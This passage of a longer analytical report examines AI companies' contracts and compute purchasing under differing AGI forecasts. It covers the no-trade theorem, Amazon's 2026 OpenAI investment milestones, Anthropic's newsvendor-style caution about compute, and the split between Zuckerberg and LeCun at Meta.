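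Economic theorists have been suspicious of such deals for decades. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey considered traders who had already made every deal that suited them, did not enjoy risk, and agreed about what any piece of evidence would mean. They proved that if each trader then learns something in private, it cannot be common knowledge that everyone expects to gain from a new trade, because each trader learns from the others' willingness to deal.

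In the invented example, the laboratory sees experimental results that the cloud company doesn't. If the laboratory suddenly offers $30 billion for rights that the cloud company values at $5 billion, the cloud company should ask what the laboratory has found out. If it responds by raising its estimate to 40%, it will want at least $40 billion. An offer of $45 billion would then give it further reason to raise its estimate, and the two may never agree on a price.

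The theorem doesn't rule out a first contract between partners who start from different opinions, because they haven't yet made every deal that suits them. Forecasts of AGI often differ in this way, even among people with similar training and the same data. But a cloud company can't easily tell whether its partner has a different opinion or better information, and it should be more cautious if the partner may know more.

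A second objection applies even when the partners differ only in opinion. Economists commonly hold that a change is an improvement if everyone affected prefers it, a rule known as the Pareto principle. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin argued in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) that this rule is unconvincing when people prefer the same thing for incompatible reasons. The cloud company approves of the sale because it wants money and thinks AGI is far off, while the laboratory approves because it wants the rights and thinks AGI is near. Each would withdraw if it accepted the other's forecast, so their shared approval gives an outsider little evidence that the sale is a good idea.

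*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014), by Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler, proposes a test for such cases. A deal counts as an improvement only if everyone involved gains by their own forecast, as usual, and there is also some single forecast by which they would all gain. Nobody needs to believe that single forecast, but its existence shows that the deal could make sense without a disagreement. The $30 billion sale fails the test because the cloud company gains only if the chance of AGI is below 30%, and the laboratory only if it is above 30%. Changing the price moves that threshold, but there is still no forecast by which both gain.

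A deal that fails this test may still be legal and freely chosen, and companies often make bets. The test matters to a director who has to approve the deal. If the only reason to sign is that the other side is wrong about when advanced AI will arrive, the director should want to know why the other side, which may know more, disagrees.

Many contingent contracts are more than bets, however. In *Betting on the Future* (1999), Max Bazerman and James Gillespie recommended such contracts to managers partly because they let partners share risk and give each other reasons to perform well. Either purpose can make a deal pass the test.

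The first reason both companies might want the sale is that they differ in how much risk they will accept. Before the sale, the cloud company holds rights that will turn out to be worth $100 billion or nothing, and afterwards it has $30 billion whatever happens. Suppose both companies put the chance of AGI at 35%, so that the rights are worth $35 billion on average. A cautious cloud company might still prefer a certain $30 billion, and a laboratory that minded risk less would gain $5 billion on average by buying the rights. Both would then want the sale even though they agree about the date. This is a weak defence of Microsoft's clause, though, because Microsoft was far larger than OpenAI and better able to bear a loss.

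The sale can also change how hard the laboratory works. Suppose both companies think the chance of AGI by 2030 is 25% if the cloud company keeps the rights and 40% if the laboratory owns them and invests more. At a price of $30 billion, the cloud company gives up rights worth $25 billion on average, and the laboratory gets rights worth $40 billion on average. Both gain if the extra effort costs the laboratory less than $10 billion. People outside the contract may not gain, because a laboratory that rushes to build AGI can also neglect safety work.

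OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so its directors could have wanted the 2019 clause, which kept AGI out of Microsoft's commercial licence, whether they expected AGI in ten years or fifty. If control over AGI was worth more to them than a licence to it was to Microsoft, both sides could gain from the clause even if they agreed on when AGI would arrive. The clause was therefore probably not purely a bet on timing, though outsiders cannot tell how much of its appeal came from conflicting forecasts.

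### Triggers that a court can check

A contingent contract works only if the partners can establish whether the event it depends on has happened. Oliver Hart and John Moore's *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) distinguishes what the partners can observe from what they can prove to a court. A publisher and an author may both know that a manuscript is poor, but a judge can't easily rule on its quality, so promises that depend on such things are hard to enforce.

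AGI is a harder case than the poor manuscript, because the partners may still disagree after seeing all the evidence. A court applying the phrase "most economically valuable work" would have to decide which work counts, how well a system must perform it and who should measure the results. It would probably hear well-qualified experts on both sides.

When a court can't settle the matter, the outcome depends heavily on who has the power to decide it first. A board can benefit from that power without ever using it. In the earlier example, the clause cost the cloud company $14 billion on average, so the laboratory could ask for concessions worth several billion dollars in return for dropping it.

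Partners can replace AGI in a contract with something easier to measure, but then they are no longer betting on when AGI will arrive. A laboratory can train its models to pass a named benchmark without making them much more useful. Auditors can confirm revenue, though it depends partly on how widely people adopt the technology. A fixed date needs almost no checking, but it removes any reward for predicting AGI correctly.

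A share listing is easy to verify, so a judge can quickly decide whether a payment that depends on it is due. A company that wants to list in the United States files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, and its shares begin trading on a known day. However, a listing doesn't measure AI ability, and the company has considerable control over its timing.

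### Amazon's commitment of February 2026

Amazon's deal with OpenAI required it to invest more if OpenAI listed its shares or met milestones that the companies kept secret. On 27 February 2026 they announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the SEC that day, Amazon had to buy $15 billion of shares on 31 March, subject to certain conditions, and agreed to buy another $35 billion later. It could buy any of the later shares whenever it chose, but had to buy all that remained once OpenAI met the "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. The obligation would end if neither had happened by 31 December 2028.

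Amazon also filed the contract for the $35 billion, with parts removed. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter agreement between the two companies, calls the secret trigger a "Mandatory Funding Event" and has asterisks in place of its definition. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and Amazon then had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. Amazon marked the missing passages as immaterial and confidential, but SEC rules require a statement of that kind for such omissions, so it doesn't indicate what the passages contain.

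The full listing procedure is public. OpenAI had to notify Amazon at least six weeks before it expected to list. Amazon had to pay four weeks after that notice or five business days after OpenAI published its registration statement, whichever was later. Amazon's payment could therefore fall due before the shares began trading.

A disagreement about timelines mattered less in this arrangement than under Microsoft's AGI clause. A declaration of AGI would have taken rights away from Microsoft, whereas OpenAI's milestone would have required Amazon to buy shares at a fixed price. Dividing the $35 billion by the 50.9 million shares in the letter gives about $688 a share. If the milestone was a great technical achievement, OpenAI's shares would probably have been worth more than that by then, and Amazon would have been glad to buy them. A listing at a disappointing price was a bigger risk for Amazon,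 because it would have had to pay the February price, subject to any adjustments the contract allowed, for shares that other investors were buying for less.

The alternative trigger also reduced the effect of conflicting forecasts. Two Amazon executives might both see a 70% chance that OpenAI will list by the end of 2028, while one sees a 5% chance that it will reach the milestone by then and the other sees a 60% chance. If the two events are independent, the first executive puts the chance that Amazon must pay at 71.5% and the second puts it at 88%. Their forecasts differ by 55 percentage points for the milestone but by only 16.5 for the payment, so they could approve the same budget.

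Even the sceptic's risk was limited, because the obligation lasted less than three years. Under Microsoft's original terms, by contrast, OpenAI's board could have declared AGI years later and immediately changed the partners' rights.

Either company could ask the Delaware Chancery Court, a specialist business court that sits without a jury, to order the other to perform. Under the letter, Amazon's duty depended on the milestone actually occurring. On the visible wording, OpenAI's honest belief that it had occurred would not have been enough, although the missing definition could have left that judgement to OpenAI or to someone else. A court could plainly enforce the listing trigger, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether it could enforce the milestone.

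Amazon also had commercial reasons to invest. On the same day, it announced that OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion cloud computing contract. The addition included about two gigawatts' worth of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. GeekWire noted that a large nuclear plant produces about one gigawatt. Amazon's obligation to invest the $35 billion would end if a separate agreement to sell services based on OpenAI's models ended.

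These terms probably satisfy the test that Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed. Amazon gained a very large customer for its chips, and OpenAI gained capital and computing power. Both companies could expect to benefit under the same forecast, so neither needed the other to be wrong about AGI.

### The claim that the milestone was AGI

On 25 February, before the companies signed, The Information reported that the $35 billion would depend on a share listing or an AGI milestone, citing people familiar with the talks. Sharma wrote in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* that the companies were still negotiating the terms and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Two days later the filings confirmed much of it, including the division of the money and the listing trigger. That gives some reason to trust The Information's sources on the AGI milestone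 too. But the companies could have changed the milestone in those two days, or the sources could have used "AGI" as shorthand for something narrower.

Later reports did not settle the question. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) referred to a "technological milestone". In May, *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), by Calcbench, a firm that analyses company accounts, attributed the AGI reading to the Financial Times. Calcbench had reviewed Amazon's quarterly report, which again mentions only specified milestones in its passage on OpenAI. The press reports may share sources, so having several of them adds little evidence.

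On the day of the announcement, Altman said on CNBC, alongside Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." This is good evidence that Amazon would not lose rights at AGI, but weak evidence about what would trigger the $35 billion. GeekWire took the remark as a signal that Amazon's contract had no AGI clause like Microsoft's. But Altman was talking about deals that stop at AGI, and a milestone that required Amazon to pay would not stop the deal. He could therefore have said this truthfully even if the milestone was AGI.

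Amazon announced that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months", once certain conditions were met. Few investors would expect AGI, strictly defined, within months, so the phrase could mean that the milestone was more modest, or that Amazon expected OpenAI to go public soon or planned to buy the shares early.

The deal included a secret milestone, which unnamed people described to reporters as AGI or as something technological, but the public record does not show that AGI was the trigger. If it was, the contract must have contained some definition of AGI, and nobody has published it. Neither company has published when Amazon's executives expected AGI, so the case can't show that different timelines shaped the terms.

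### Payment without a listing

Amazon disclosed on 31 July 2026 that it had paid the full $50 billion. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that it paid $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid.

OpenAI was at least preparing to list. It said in June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported, but it had not decided when to list, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. The confidential draft did not oblige Amazon to pay, because the letter also required OpenAI to give notice and publish its registration statement. None of the reports of Amazon's payment mentions a published statement.

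Amazon bought the shares in stages, which suggests that it was acting by choice, at least at first. If OpenAI had reached the milestone, Amazon would normally have had to buy all the remaining shares within days. Instead it bought $13.7 billion of them in the second quarter and left $21.3 billion for later, which fits its right to buy any portion at any time. This is not conclusive, because the letter also allowed a partial purchase when the law prevented a full one. The size of the last payment doesn't show whether Amazon had a choice, since it would have bought everything that remained either way.

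The Financial Times gave a commercial explanation. Amazon chose to pay although neither trigger had been met, according to 张's Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. People familiar with the matter said Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over whether OpenAI's deal with Amazon broke Microsoft's own agreement with OpenAI. The new terms removed that risk and made the partnership more valuable to Amazon.

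This account relies on unnamed sources, but it fits the dates, since Amazon made none of the $35 billion in purchases before the second quarter began. It also suggests that Amazon was waiting for a rival's lawyers, whatever Amazon believed about AGI. Amazon wasn't relying on OpenAI alone, either. By the end of July it had committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, and had paid $18 billion of that.

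Because Amazon paid early, the companies never had to agree in public on whether OpenAI had reached the milestone. Paying in full also ended Amazon's obligations to buy shares under the letter. Five weeks later, Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but Amazon had nothing left to pay under the letter, however the missing definition was worded.

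## Anthropic: expecting AGI soon and buying compute cautiously

Unlike Amazon's executives, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has often said publicly when he expects AGI, and he expects it soon. Yet he has bought compute more cautiously than some of his competitors.

### Patel's challenge and Amodei's answer

In February 2026, Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners in intellect and can use a computer as people do. He put the chance of this within ten years at 90%. He also had a hunch, which he rated at about 50%, that it would take only one to three years.

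Anthropic officially forecast that AGI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Patel argued that AI workers this capable would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so a company that expected them so soon should want the largest data centre it could get. Anthropic's restraint seemed to him more suited to a company that expected AGI later.

In reply, Amodei distinguished between when the technology would arrive and when it would bring in revenue. He was fairly sure of the first to within a year or two. The revenue might follow one or two years later, or possibly as many as five, though he doubted it would take that long. Like Kapoor and colleagues, he used the slow approval of new drugs as an example.

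This uncertainty is expensive because a data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve. Anthropic therefore had to decide in early 2026 how much compute it would want in 2027. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If tenfold growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. It would reach only $250 billion with fivefold growth, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth started a year late.

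Amodei then described a case in which Anthropic bought for the fastest timeline, ordering $1 trillion of compute a year for five years from the end of 2027, or $5 trillion in all. If revenue came to $800 billion a year instead of $1 trillion, he said, there was "no hedge on earth" that could keep Anthropic from going bankrupt. The $200 billion shortfall in a single year would equal more than half the company's value, which investors had just put at $380 billion, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Lenders would also be least willing to help just after growth had disappointed them.

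He therefore planned to buy enough compute to support hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue rather than trillions, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away. He said the purchases would cover "pretty strong upside worlds", but not a tenfold increase every year.

Patel objected that real geniuses would not have to wait for a bank or a drug company to hire them. They could start their own companies or work on improving AI, so he would buy $5 trillion of compute to run them. Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would really bring much more benefit than buying $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but said a company whose timing was wrong by a single year could go bankrupt before it benefited.

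Patel also argued from the slow end of Amodei's range. He said that if the geniuses would arrive within three years at most, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029, and its purchases did not seem to be on that scale. Amodei answered with figures for the whole industry. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year, to reach about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, that comes to between $3 trillion and $4.5 trillion a year. But he declined to give Anthropic's share, so his answer did not show that Anthropic's purchases matched its forecast.

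Finally, Patel suggested that Amodei's position would suit someone who thought AI was ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. "That's just not my view," Amodei replied. In the slowest case he found plausible, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, with revenue in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030.

### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers have a standard model, the newsvendor problem, for deciding how much to buy before demand is clear. A newspaper seller must order papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Each paper too few costs the seller a profit, and each paper too many costs what the seller paid for it. One more paper is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it, multiplied by the profit, is larger than the chance of not selling it, multiplied by the loss. The seller should therefore stop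 at the amount where

chance that demand is no more than the order = cost of buying too little ÷ (cost of buying too little + cost of buying too much)

with both costs counted per paper. If the two costs are equal, the result is 50%, and the seller orders enough for the median day. If a missing paper costs $1 and a leftover paper costs $9, the result is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The seller then covers only the 10th percentile of demand, and will run out on about nine days in ten despite having ordered correctly.

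Suppose the head of an AI lab must decide in early 2026 how much compute to reserve for 2028. She thinks AGI will probably arrive by the end of 2027, but she is unsure how quickly customers will adopt it.

| What happens | Chance | Compute the laboratory could use profitably in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI by the end of 2027, and growth slows | 15% | $50 billion |
| No AGI by the end of 2027, but growth continues | 25% | $150 billion |
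| AGI by the end of 2027, and customers adopt it slowly | 40% | $300 billion |
| AGI by the end of 2027, and customers adopt it quickly | 20% | $1,000 billion |

She gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, so her median date is less than two years away. With this same forecast, she should order $50 billion of compute if buying too much costs nine times as much as buying too little, $300 billion if the two mistakes cost the same, and $1 trillion if buying too little costs nine times as much as buying too much.

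A colleague who sees only a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 may want to buy more than she does. If he divides the remaining uncertainty in the same proportions but thinks both mistakes would be equally costly, he should order $150 billion, three times what she orders at costs of 1 and 9. Expectations about AGI still make some difference, since her order would also rise to $150 billion if she kept those costs but raised her own estimate from 60% to 80%. But an outsider who sees only the orders can't tell who expects AGI sooner, so Patel's inference from Anthropic's purchases to its timeline was weak.

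Amodei has not published his estimates of the two costs, but he gave Patel a simplified example in which $50 billion of compute for customers supports $150 billion of revenue. Each missing dollar of compute would then cost $2 of profit, and each unused dollar would waste $1. The rule gives 2 ÷ (2 + 1), so a company with these costs should buy enough compute to meet demand up to the 67th percentile, which is not cautious.

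The risk of bankruptcy is the reason to buy less, and the simple rule handles it badly because it assumes that every unused unit costs the same. A company can absorb some waste and, as Amodei pointed out, use spare compute for research. The losses become enormous only once it can no longer pay its bills. A buyer at risk of bankruptcy may do better to ask how large an order it could survive in a bad year. The answer depends heavily on the buyer's other income, and Meta, which has a large advertising business, judged that buying too little was the greater danger. Amodei's remark about strong upside worlds suggests that Anthropic bought well above the 10th percentile.

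### Growth of 80-fold a year

On 6 May 2026 Amodei told Anthropic's developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold growth but had seen "80x growth per year in revenue and usage" in the first quarter. He called the surge "just crazy" and "too hard to handle", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*. Despite that headline, the figure is an annualised rate, or how much Anthropic would have grown over a year at the first quarter's pace.

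A company that grows 80-fold in a year at a steady rate multiplies its revenue by 2.99 each quarter (the fourth root of 80). Anthropic's revenue therefore roughly tripled between January and March. Tenfold annual growth would have multiplied it by about 1.78.

Published figures support this. Anthropic put its run-rate revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, at $9 billion at the end of 2025. Tripling would have brought it to $27 billion at the end of March. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes the company's early April announcement that it had passed $30 billion. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives intermediate figures of $14 billion in February and $19 billion in March.

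The revenue Anthropic booked is separate evidence that its run rate tripled. A run rate that climbed steadily from $9 billion to $27 billion over three months would produce about $4.1 billion of sales. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, reports from the registration statement the company filed in October that it booked $4.7 billion in the first quarter.

Under the tenfold plan, the run rate at the end of March would have been about $16 billion, so actual demand was about two-thirds higher. The compute shortage may have been even worse, because Amodei had said in February that Anthropic's purchases would not cover a full tenfold increase. He had also guessed that growth would slow somewhat during 2026.

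### The shortage and the deals that followed

Anthropic limited how much its customers could use its models at peak hours, and paying customers also experienced outages. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits. Some subscribers said on social media that they were cancelling Anthropic's service. They also complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which performed worse for several weeks from early March because of three bugs, so the cancellations can't all be attributed to Anthropic buying too little compute.

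In April Anthropic signed two agreements for compute. One, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, gave it access to five gigawatts. In the other, Amazon agreed to provide up to five gigawatts more, and Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services in the next ten years.

Anthropic got its quickest relief from its compute shortage through a deal with Elon Musk, who had called the company "misanthropic and evil" three months earlier. His rocket company, SpaceX, had acquired his AI company, xAI, in February. In May, Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and about 300 megawatts of power, all available within the month. Anthropic then doubled the five-hour usage limits for Claude Code on its paid plans and stopped reducing individual subscribers' limits at peak hours.

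Musk had spare capacity because xAI had made the opposite mistake and bought too much compute. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Axios that xAI's chatbot, Grok, never had enough users to fill Colossus 1. Anthropic's rent let SpaceX avoid writing off billions of dollars of idle chips. Overbuying cost Musk much less than it might have, but only because another company badly needed compute. If demand for AI had fallen short across the industry, as Amodei feared, xAI would have had trouble finding a tenant, and so would Anthropic if it had also overbought.

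The first SpaceX contract costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. By October, a series of such deals had brought the possible total to $120.5 billion, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Such a contract partly provides the hedge that Amodei said did not exist. Anthropic can give notice if demand falls, although only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. But SpaceX can also give notice, and might do so just when compute is scarce.

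Anthropic pays extra for this flexibility. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company's updated registration statement, in which Anthropic disclosed $5.0 billion of third-quarter compute under short-term commitments with an unnamed supplier and said it cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term compute. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. At the earlier rate, it would have spent about $1.7 billion less on compute for the same revenue. The difference is a rough estimate of what buying late cost, though research spending may account for part of it. Anthropic recorded an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, which it blamed mainly on the short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

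The company is also trying to delay some decisions in its long-term plans. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it secures data-centre space early but waits to commit to chips until its needs are clearer. Staging its commitments this way should reduce its losses if its forecast is wrong.

### OpenAI's larger bet

OpenAI had much larger plans. In 2025 it announced partnerships with Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and AMD for more than 30 gigawatts of compute, while Anthropic reportedly planned at least ten, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*. Amodei told Patel he had the impression that some companies had not "written down the spreadsheet" and were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool". He didn't name any company, but The Decoder thought OpenAI was the likely target.

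In April 2026 OpenAI used Anthropic's shortage of compute to defend its own spending. It told investors in a memo that compute had become "a product constraint" and that Anthropic was "on a meaningfully smaller curve". Key Context, whose author agreed with OpenAI, published the figures. OpenAI said its capacity had reached 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. It expected Anthropic to have three or four gigawatts by the end of 2026 and seven or eight by the end of 2027. OpenAI had already identified more than eight gigawatts and was planning for 30 by 2030.

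The estimates of Anthropic's capacity come from a competitor that wanted to impress its investors. Even if they are accurate, OpenAI had only about 36% more compute than Anthropic in 2025. Most of OpenAI's advantage was still to come, which limits how much of Anthropic's trouble in early 2026 the companies' different long-term orders can explain.

Revenue also depended on more than compute capacity. OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's was more than $30 billion by early April 2026, although it had less compute. Many of Anthropic's sales were to businesses that wanted Claude Code, and it won them despite OpenAI's spare capacity. The extra compute did let OpenAI offer higher limits to customers whom Anthropic was restricting.

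Investors seemed to prefer Anthropic's approach, at least in the spring. Axios cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares. In late May Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's $852 billion. But a 2026 valuation is only another forecast. OpenAI did not expect to reach 30 gigawatts until 2030, so its revenue to date is better evidence about its current products than about its compute orders. A fair test would compare OpenAI's revenue with its bills once most of the compute is running.

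### What one quarter can and cannot show

A buyer who fears bankruptcy should expect to run short of compute much of the time, so Anthropic's shortage does not by itself prove that Amodei chose badly. A critic would have to show that his forecast of demand was unreasonable when he made it, or that he misjudged how damaging it would be to buy too much or too little.

The first quarter is some evidence against Amodei's forecast, because he expected growth to slow and it accelerated sharply. But one surprise is little evidence of how good a forecaster is, since someone who rightly gives such a quarter a 5% chance should still see one about every five years.

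Anthropic's booked revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The last increase was 47%, or about 4.6-fold growth over a year if sustained. That is slightly below the fivefold growth that Amodei had said would ruin a company that bought compute for tenfold growth. If revenue grows another 47% in the fourth quarter, Anthropic will book about $25 billion, an annual rate of $100 billion. Tenfold growth from the start of 2026 would have led to the same rate, so the plan may prove roughly right for the whole year even though it was badly wrong in the spring.

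The causes of the slowdown are uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, pointed to customers' dislike of several Anthropic models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and expected growth to pick up again. Williams suggested that demand for Claude Code may be close to saturation. A shortage of compute could also have held back sales in any of these quarters. If so, the reported revenue understates both demand and how far off Anthropic's plan was.

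The much larger purchase that Patel had in mind still looks dangerous. Starting from its third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion a year, Anthropic would need to grow by 71% a quarter for five quarters to reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. At 47% a quarter, it would reach about $460 billion, less than half its annual compute bill in Amodei's example. The events of 2026 suggest that Anthropic should have bought somewhat more compute for that year, but not that it should have ordered trillions of dollars' worth for the years after.

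Anthropic's customers saw the usage limits that resulted from its caution, and its accounts include the expensive short-term compute. A larger order might have bankrupted the company, but Anthropic did not place one, so that outcome was never observed. Judging the decision only by what happened therefore makes caution look worse than it was. Still, the visible effects were bearable. Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter, which fits Amodei's earlier remark to Patel that AI companies profit when they underestimate demand and lose money when they overestimate it.

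By November Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for compute, with payments running to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Amodei said on 19 November that the sum looked smaller next to the company's cash and revenue, and that Anthropic still tended to estimate its future needs conservatively (Sina, *Anthropic CEO回应9000亿美元AI投入承诺*, 2026).

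The near-term figures support him. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, and it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It could cover the first year's payments even if sales fell sharply. But it expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. That is roughly one and a half times its annualised third-quarter revenue, before any other expenses. About $214 billion of the long-term total, as it stood in early November, is conditional or can be terminated, but Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that part after September 2027, so avoiding it would do little to reduce payments before then.

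Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments to it. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It has been offering discounts to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years, which would shift some of the risk of a wrong forecast to them.

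## Meta: a chief scientist and a chief executive with different expectations

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, weighed the same two mistakes as Amodei and concluded that building too little was worse. He wanted Meta to be ready for superintelligence within a few years. Meanwhile, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was telling audiences that large language models (LLMs), the technology Meta was racing to improve, would never reach even human-level AI. LeCun left at the end of 2025 to start his own company.

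### Why LeCun thought language models would fall short

An LLM learns mainly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, accepts that LLMs are useful. But in a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he listed four abilities that intelligent beings have and LLMs lack or have only in primitive form: understanding the physical world, remembering things over time, reasoning and planning. In July 2025 he added that an LLM spends a fixed amount of computation on every response, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He did not expect larger models to solve these problems.

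LeCun wants a world model instead. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defines this as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. A robot with a good world model could imagine several ways of moving a full cup, predict which would spill it, and choose one that wouldn't. LeCun argued that AI agents built on LLMs act with almost no ability to predict the results, which he called a bad and possibly dangerous way to choose an action.

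His proposed method is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns largely from video. A system that tries to predict every pixel of a scene wastes resources on details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. JEPA turns parts of the video into compact descriptions and learns to predict the descriptions of the missing parts, so it can ignore such details.

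Some of the claims on LeCun's 2024 list now look wrong. METR's finding that Mythos usually completes software tasks of about three hours is hard to reconcile with his remark that LLMs "certainly can't plan". Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, so they use more computation on harder problems. His argument about the physical world has held up better, because software tasks don't test it.

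LeCun's dates were earlier than his reputation suggests. While at Meta he said human-level AI was "clearly not in the next 5 years" (The Decoder, *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not...*), and later that it might take ten (Digital Watch, *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns*). Ten years from any point in his time at Meta ends by 2035, well before the median LEAP expert's date of 2050. In April 2026 he told the Brown audience that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path. These statements mostly concern the earliest plausible date, so they don't reveal his median.

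### Zuckerberg's case for building early

In July 2025 Zuckerberg told Jessica Lessin of The Information that the industry was debating whether superintelligence would take three, five or seven years, and that he didn't think anyone knew. He said Meta should "bet and act as if" it would be ready in two to three, because he believed there was "a shot at that" (Lessin, 2025, *Inside Zuckerberg's AI Playbook*). This was a planning assumption, which he could have made even if his median forecast was seven years.

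Zuckerberg explained the reasoning on the Access podcast on 18 September 2025 (Zuckerberg and Heath, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*). He said misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but "the risk is higher on the other side". If superintelligence proved possible in three years and Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five, the company would be poorly positioned for what he expected to be the most important technology in history. Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*, reports the remark alongside Meta's pledge to invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said the pledge covered all the company's American investment plans, including data centres and business operations.

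The argument depends on probabilities that Zuckerberg did not give. Suppose building for the three-year date wastes $200 billion if superintelligence takes longer, but avoids all the losses Meta would suffer from being late if it arrives by then. An executive who sees a 20% chance of the early date should build for it if being late would cost more than $800 billion. At a 2% chance, being late would have to cost more than $9.8 trillion to justify building. Someone who agreed with LeCun that LLMs could not reach superintelligence would see even less reason to hurry, although Meta could use many of the same chips to train world models.

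Zuckerberg cited early signs of AI improving itself as evidence that superintelligence was in sight. One Facebook team had used Llama 4, Meta's latest LLM, to build an agent that improved parts of the Facebook algorithm. Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* reports that he compared the agent's changes to work that would earn a mid-level engineer a promotion, but said they were still a small share of all improvements. This shows that AI could do useful engineering in 2025, but it is weak evidence for superintelligence by 2028.

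He also thought an AI bubble was "quite possible". In past building booms, he said, companies took on too much debt and failed when demand lagged for a couple of years. He had told Lessin that Meta could pay for its data centres out of its own cash flow. Overbuilding would therefore hurt Meta without causing the ruin that Amodei feared for Anthropic, but the cash flow offers less protection as Meta's spending grows.

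### The new lab and LeCun's departure

LeCun joined the company, then called Facebook, in 2013 to found its long-term research group, FAIR. He told the Financial Times, in Heikkilä's *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, that he had set three conditions: he would keep his job at New York University, he would not move to California, and FAIR would publish its results. He ran FAIR for five years and then served as chief AI scientist for seven.

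After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Zuckerberg created a separate unit to turn generative AI research into products, and Meta focused on its Llama models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed users. LeCun said the team had "fudged" its results a little by using different versions of the model for different benchmarks, and that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved.

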